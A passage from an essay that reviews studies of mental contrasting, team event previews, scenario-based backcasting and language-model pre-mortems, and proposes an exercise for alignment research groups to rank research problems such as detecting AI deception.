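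Alignment researchers could benefit from naming an inner obstacle, as Oettingen's procedure in *Effects of mental contrasting on sleep and associations with stress* specifies. Participants in Gandhi's pre-mortems tended instead to blame luck or circumstances. A safety team that had to name an obstacle within its own work might write "we trust our deception test because we built it", which is a problem the team could address.

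### Event previews

Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling upcoming projects*, adapted mental contrasting for teams. In their "event preview", a team discusses five questions before a project starts:

1. What do we expect of the project?
2. What results do we want?
3. What could help us achieve them?
4. What could get in the way?
5. What is our plan?

Researchers tested the preview on 119 teams of three, who had a fixed time to solve a fictional murder by working through 20 puzzles. Some teams first spent five to seven minutes discussing the five questions, while the others started without a discussion. The teams that held a preview solved 9.20 puzzles on average, against 8.03 for the rest, a difference of 0.39 standard deviations. They also rated their communication as slightly more open, but were not significantly more confident in their team.

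The result is fragile. Schollaert and colleagues excluded three preview teams that handed in no notes or very thin ones, but had no equivalent way to exclude careless teams from the comparison group. If those three teams had solved six puzzles each, the difference in scores would not have been statistically significant. The comparison teams also did nothing beforehand, so any short conversation might have helped as much as the preview. Schollaert and colleagues consider the pre-mortem too focused on avoiding failure, but they did not test their method against it.

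They also doubt whether people can usefully simulate a project that is entirely unknown to them, and anyone planning for superintelligence is in that situation. A research group would probably do better to answer the five questions silently in writing before discussing them, as in a pre-mortem.

### One goal tested in four futures

Planners can also combine the framings by asking how to reach a good outcome in several different futures, including bad ones. Kok, van Vliet and colleagues (2011), in *Combining participative backcasting and exploratory scenario development*, did this for Europe's fresh water. Officials, business people, scientists and campaigners first wrote four exploratory scenarios of how the world might develop:

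- In Economy First, markets open up and inequality grows.
- In Fortress Europe, a series of crises leads Europe to close its borders and aim for self-sufficiency.
- In Policy Rules, European policies slowly fail until climate change hits hard and the public starts to support them.
- In Sustainability Eventually, extreme events push Europe towards local, sustainable government.

At a three-day workshop in 2010, four groups each took one scenario as fixed and worked back from the same goal, a sustainable water supply in 2050. Each group listed obstacles and opportunities, set milestones, chose actions and then looked for steps that would also work in the other three scenarios. The Fortress Europe group found 29 obstacles and opportunities, and the Policy Rules group, whose scenario was closest to the present, found 11. Kok and colleagues suggest that a pessimistic story may bring more obstacles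 to mind.

The groups produced 243 items. Kok and colleagues looked for items that held up everywhere, using the groups' own judgements, a final discussion, and a later comparison of the four plans. This gave 15 "robust elements", including public–private partnerships, farm policy reform, flood prevention, and economic instruments such as water pricing. Only raising public awareness came out of all three analyses. Some of the 15 were obstacles, such as lack of money, which appeared in all four plans.

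Kok and colleagues concluded that none of these elements seemed fully robust, because the groups disagreed about when to act, who should act and who should pay. The groups also had very different ideas of what technological development meant, though all of them wanted it. They gave plenty of detail about when things should happen but little about who should do them. Of the 13 participants who filled in a questionnaire, 85 per cent were satisfied with the scenarios but only 54 per cent with the strategies.

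Participants also found it hard to keep a bad future fixed while planning a good one. One was "confused by starting with a desired end-point". The Economy First plan relied on awareness campaigns that weren't in its scenario, and the Sustainability Eventually plan didn't account for a split between wet and dry countries that was in its scenario. Alignment researchers could make the same mistake by planning for a future in which companies race while implicitly assuming that the companies wait for test results.

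Each group also weakened the goal to fit its scenario. In effect, the Economy First group planned for sustainable water as far as economic interests allowed. An alignment group that took commercial competition as fixed might similarly plan for AI that is as safe as competition allows. The group should record any such change to its goal, since the change may determine how much research the plan seems to need.

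### Exercises run by language models

Language models can write imagined outcomes quickly, and two studies from 2026 suggest how to use them. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a model can predict what its own forecasts will depend on. It defines a crux as a question to which repeated runs of a model give different answers, and whose answer could change the conclusion.

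For 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, GPT-5 nano wrote about 30 forecasts each, and GPT-5.4 mini compared pairs of forecasts to find the cruxes. GPT-5.4 tried to predict the cruxes from the question alone, using 11 different prompts. One prompt was a pre-mortem in both directions, in which the model had to imagine that the consensus forecast had been badly wrong, first too high and then too low, and work back to the facts that forecasters had misjudged.

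The researchers grouped similar cruxes and counted how many groups contained cruxes from both the predicted and the actual lists. They then shuffled the labels at random to see how much overlap to expect if the two lists had been alike. They repeated the study with 59 American college basketball games, using different prompts. In the basketball rows of the table, a single model wrote the forecasts, predicted the cruxes and extracted the actual ones.

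| Questions | Model that predicted the cruxes | Overlap | Overlap after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | GPT-5.4 | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Basketball | GPT-5.4 nano | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Basketball | Qwen3 32B | 38.3% | 52.3% |
| Basketball | gpt-oss 120B | 11.5% | 18.6% |
| Basketball | Gemma 4 31B | 14.4% | 30.3% |

Every model's predictions overlapped with the actual cruxes less than the shuffled lists did. For example, when asked about a possible bankruptcy of Frontier Airlines, GPT-5.4 named cash reserves in general terms, while the forecasts cited the restructuring of a rival, Spirit Airlines, and a specific bankruptcy-risk score.

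This does not show how well the pre-mortem prompt works on its own, because Reber and colleagues pooled the answers to all 11 prompts and did not score them separately. GPT-5.4 also did not have the web searches used to make the forecasts, although the basketball models read the same scouting reports used for their forecasts and still did badly. A question could matter a great deal even if a model's runs agree on it, because the runs may all share the same mistake.

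The study suggests having a model write many complete stories separately and then looking for where they differ, rather than just asking it for a list of what matters. In the basketball study, five of the nine forecasts for a game contained about 61 per cent of the distinct cruxes and seven contained 83 per cent, so a group needs more than two or three stories. Comparing all the pairs for one game cost an estimated 6 to 8 cents.

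*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies plans instead of forecasts. Six models wrote step-by-step plans for 100 cooking tasks, and a simulated kitchen carried them out. The paper focuses mainly on latent failures, which don't stop the plan but spoil the result, such as cutting raw chicken on a board and later using the unwashed board for salad. A laboratory makes a similar mistake if it trains a model on a deception test and later relies on the same test as evidence.

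The study compared plans written without checks to plans checked in one of two ways. In the first, the model reviewed its finished plan against a list of common faults. In the second, called counterfactual foresight, it predicted the effects of each step before committing to it and revised the step if it saw a problem. The table gives the average number of latent failures per plan.

| Model | No check | Review of finished plan | Check before each step |
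|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.11 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.06 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.66 | 1.60 | 1.23 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1.73 | 1.35 | 1.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.92 |

Checking each step helped all six models, though it helped the weaker ones only a little. Lu and colleagues conclude that it clearly beats a later review. This holds when failures of all kinds are counted, and GPT-5.4 made 0.81 failures per plan with step-by-step checks and 1.62 with a review. The advantage mostly disappears for latent failures. Slightly fewer of the plans by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 contained a latent failure after a review than after step-by-step checks.

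The content of the check mattered more. When GPT-5.4 tracked only where things were and what state they were in, it made as many latent failures as with no check (1.13 per plan). When it looked only for safety hazards, it made about half as many (0.55). Latent failures rose to 1.98 per plan with ReAct, a method in which GPT-5.4 saw the result of each step in the kitchen as it worked, although it made almost no errors that blocked a step. A research group that relies on noticing problems as they arise could miss latent failures in the same way.

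Lu and colleagues could check every plan for a kitchen task against known rules. Nobody has such rules for plans to align superintelligence, so a group could not measure whether its model's checks were working.

### A protocol for research groups

The table shows one way for a group to combine the two framings. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, so the last column marks which steps have experimental support and which are inference.

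| Step | What the group does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forecast | Everyone privately writes down the chance of success | Inference from experiments on explanation bias |
| 2. Write | A random half writes success stories and the other half failure stories, alone and in silence | Experiments support writing alone and treating the outcome as certain; the random split is inference |
| 3. Exchange | Everyone reads a story from the other half, then writes their own story with that outcome | Experiments support explaining a second, plausible outcome; reading a colleague's story first is inference |
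| 4. Score | Writers say, for every problem on a joint list, whether researchers solved it in their stories | Experiments show that people hardly notice what a list omits; the joint list is an inferred remedy |
| 5. Change one thing | The group reverses one answer in a story and asks whether the ending changes | Inference |
| 6. Find the actors | The group names who would have to act for each solution to matter | Backcasting practice, without comparison groups |
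| 7. Rank | The group subtracts the failure score from the success score | Arithmetic, if the scores are accurate and extra effort helps equally everywhere |
| 8. Forecast again | Everyone repeats the first step | Inference |

Suppose 20 researchers use the exercise to choose among the three problems from the earlier invented example: (A) teaching models to follow ordinary instructions, (B) detecting deception and (C) proving a system safe. The leader first sets a date and defines success. After the exchange, the group has 20 success stories and 20 failure stories. For their second story, researchers choose a version of the outcome they find plausible, because Hirt and Markman found that explaining an implausible one has little effect.

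If the stories match the earlier figures, researchers solve A in 18 of 20 success stories and 16 of 20 failure stories, a difference of 10 percentage points. They solve B in 10 success stories and 2 failure stories, a difference of 40 points. If the stories were independent, chance could easily produce a gap as large as A's, but it would produce one as large as B's only about once in 70 tries. Researchers solve C too rarely for 20 stories to give it a reliable score, so the group would have to guess its score.

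Next, the group takes the 10 success stories in which researchers solved B and asks how each would have ended if they hadn't. In this example, seven would have ended in disaster, while in the other three a government slowdown would have prevented it anyway. Counting only the seven reduces B's score from 40 points to 25, which is still higher than A's.

Asking who has to act is most useful for the two failure stories in which researchers solved B. Perhaps the detector worked, but the company released the model anyway because a rival was close behind. Multiplying B's score by the chance that companies act on warnings would count the same problem twice, because those two stories have already lowered the score. Instead, the group can add a fourth problem, D, which is to agree in advance what a company must do when the detector raises an alarm. If D is solved in 12 success stories and 1 failure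 story, it scores 55 points and ranks first. Much of the work on D would be for lawyers and officials, so the group may have to pass it on.

The final order of the original three problems is B, A, C if extra effort helps equally on each, but the headcounts in the earlier example would put C first. A group should therefore report both rankings. The repeated forecast is a check on the exercise. If the people who wrote success stories first have become more optimistic than the rest, the exchange hasn't removed the effect of the first story.

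A group could have language models write more stories, but it should count these separately. Twenty stories from one model may all leave out the same possibilities, and adding them to the researchers' own would make the ranking look better supported than it is.

### Whether the order matters

Nobody appears to have tested whether a group that imagines success first chooses different research from one that imagines failure first. The nearest evidence comes from mental contrasting, in which people imagine the good future and then the obstacle. In Oettingen's experiments, some people thought about the obstacle first, and their effort did not follow their expectations in the same way as it did for people who imagined the good future first. Event previews also start with the good future, but Schollaert and colleagues did not test any other order.

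The order seems less important for correcting beliefs. Hirt and Markman mention an experiment by Craig Anderson in which people explained both possible outcomes before seeing any evidence. This also reduced their bias, so a group can do the exercise before its members have formed an opinion.

The best order may therefore depend on the group's goal. A team about to start work has reason to end with obstacles and what it will do about them. For a ranking, it is safer to have half the group imagine success first and the other half imagine failure first, as in the protocol. The leader can then compare the rankings from the two halves' first stories. With only ten people in each half, though, the comparison would reveal an effect of order only if it were large.

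Imagining success first and then obstacles also carries a risk for pessimists. In Oettingen's account, people who doubt they can overcome the obstacle give up the wish, which makes sense when they have other wishes to pursue. But a small chance of preventing a catastrophe can justify years of work. A leader with pessimists in the group should therefore ask them how much their work could raise the chance of success, not whether they expect to succeed.
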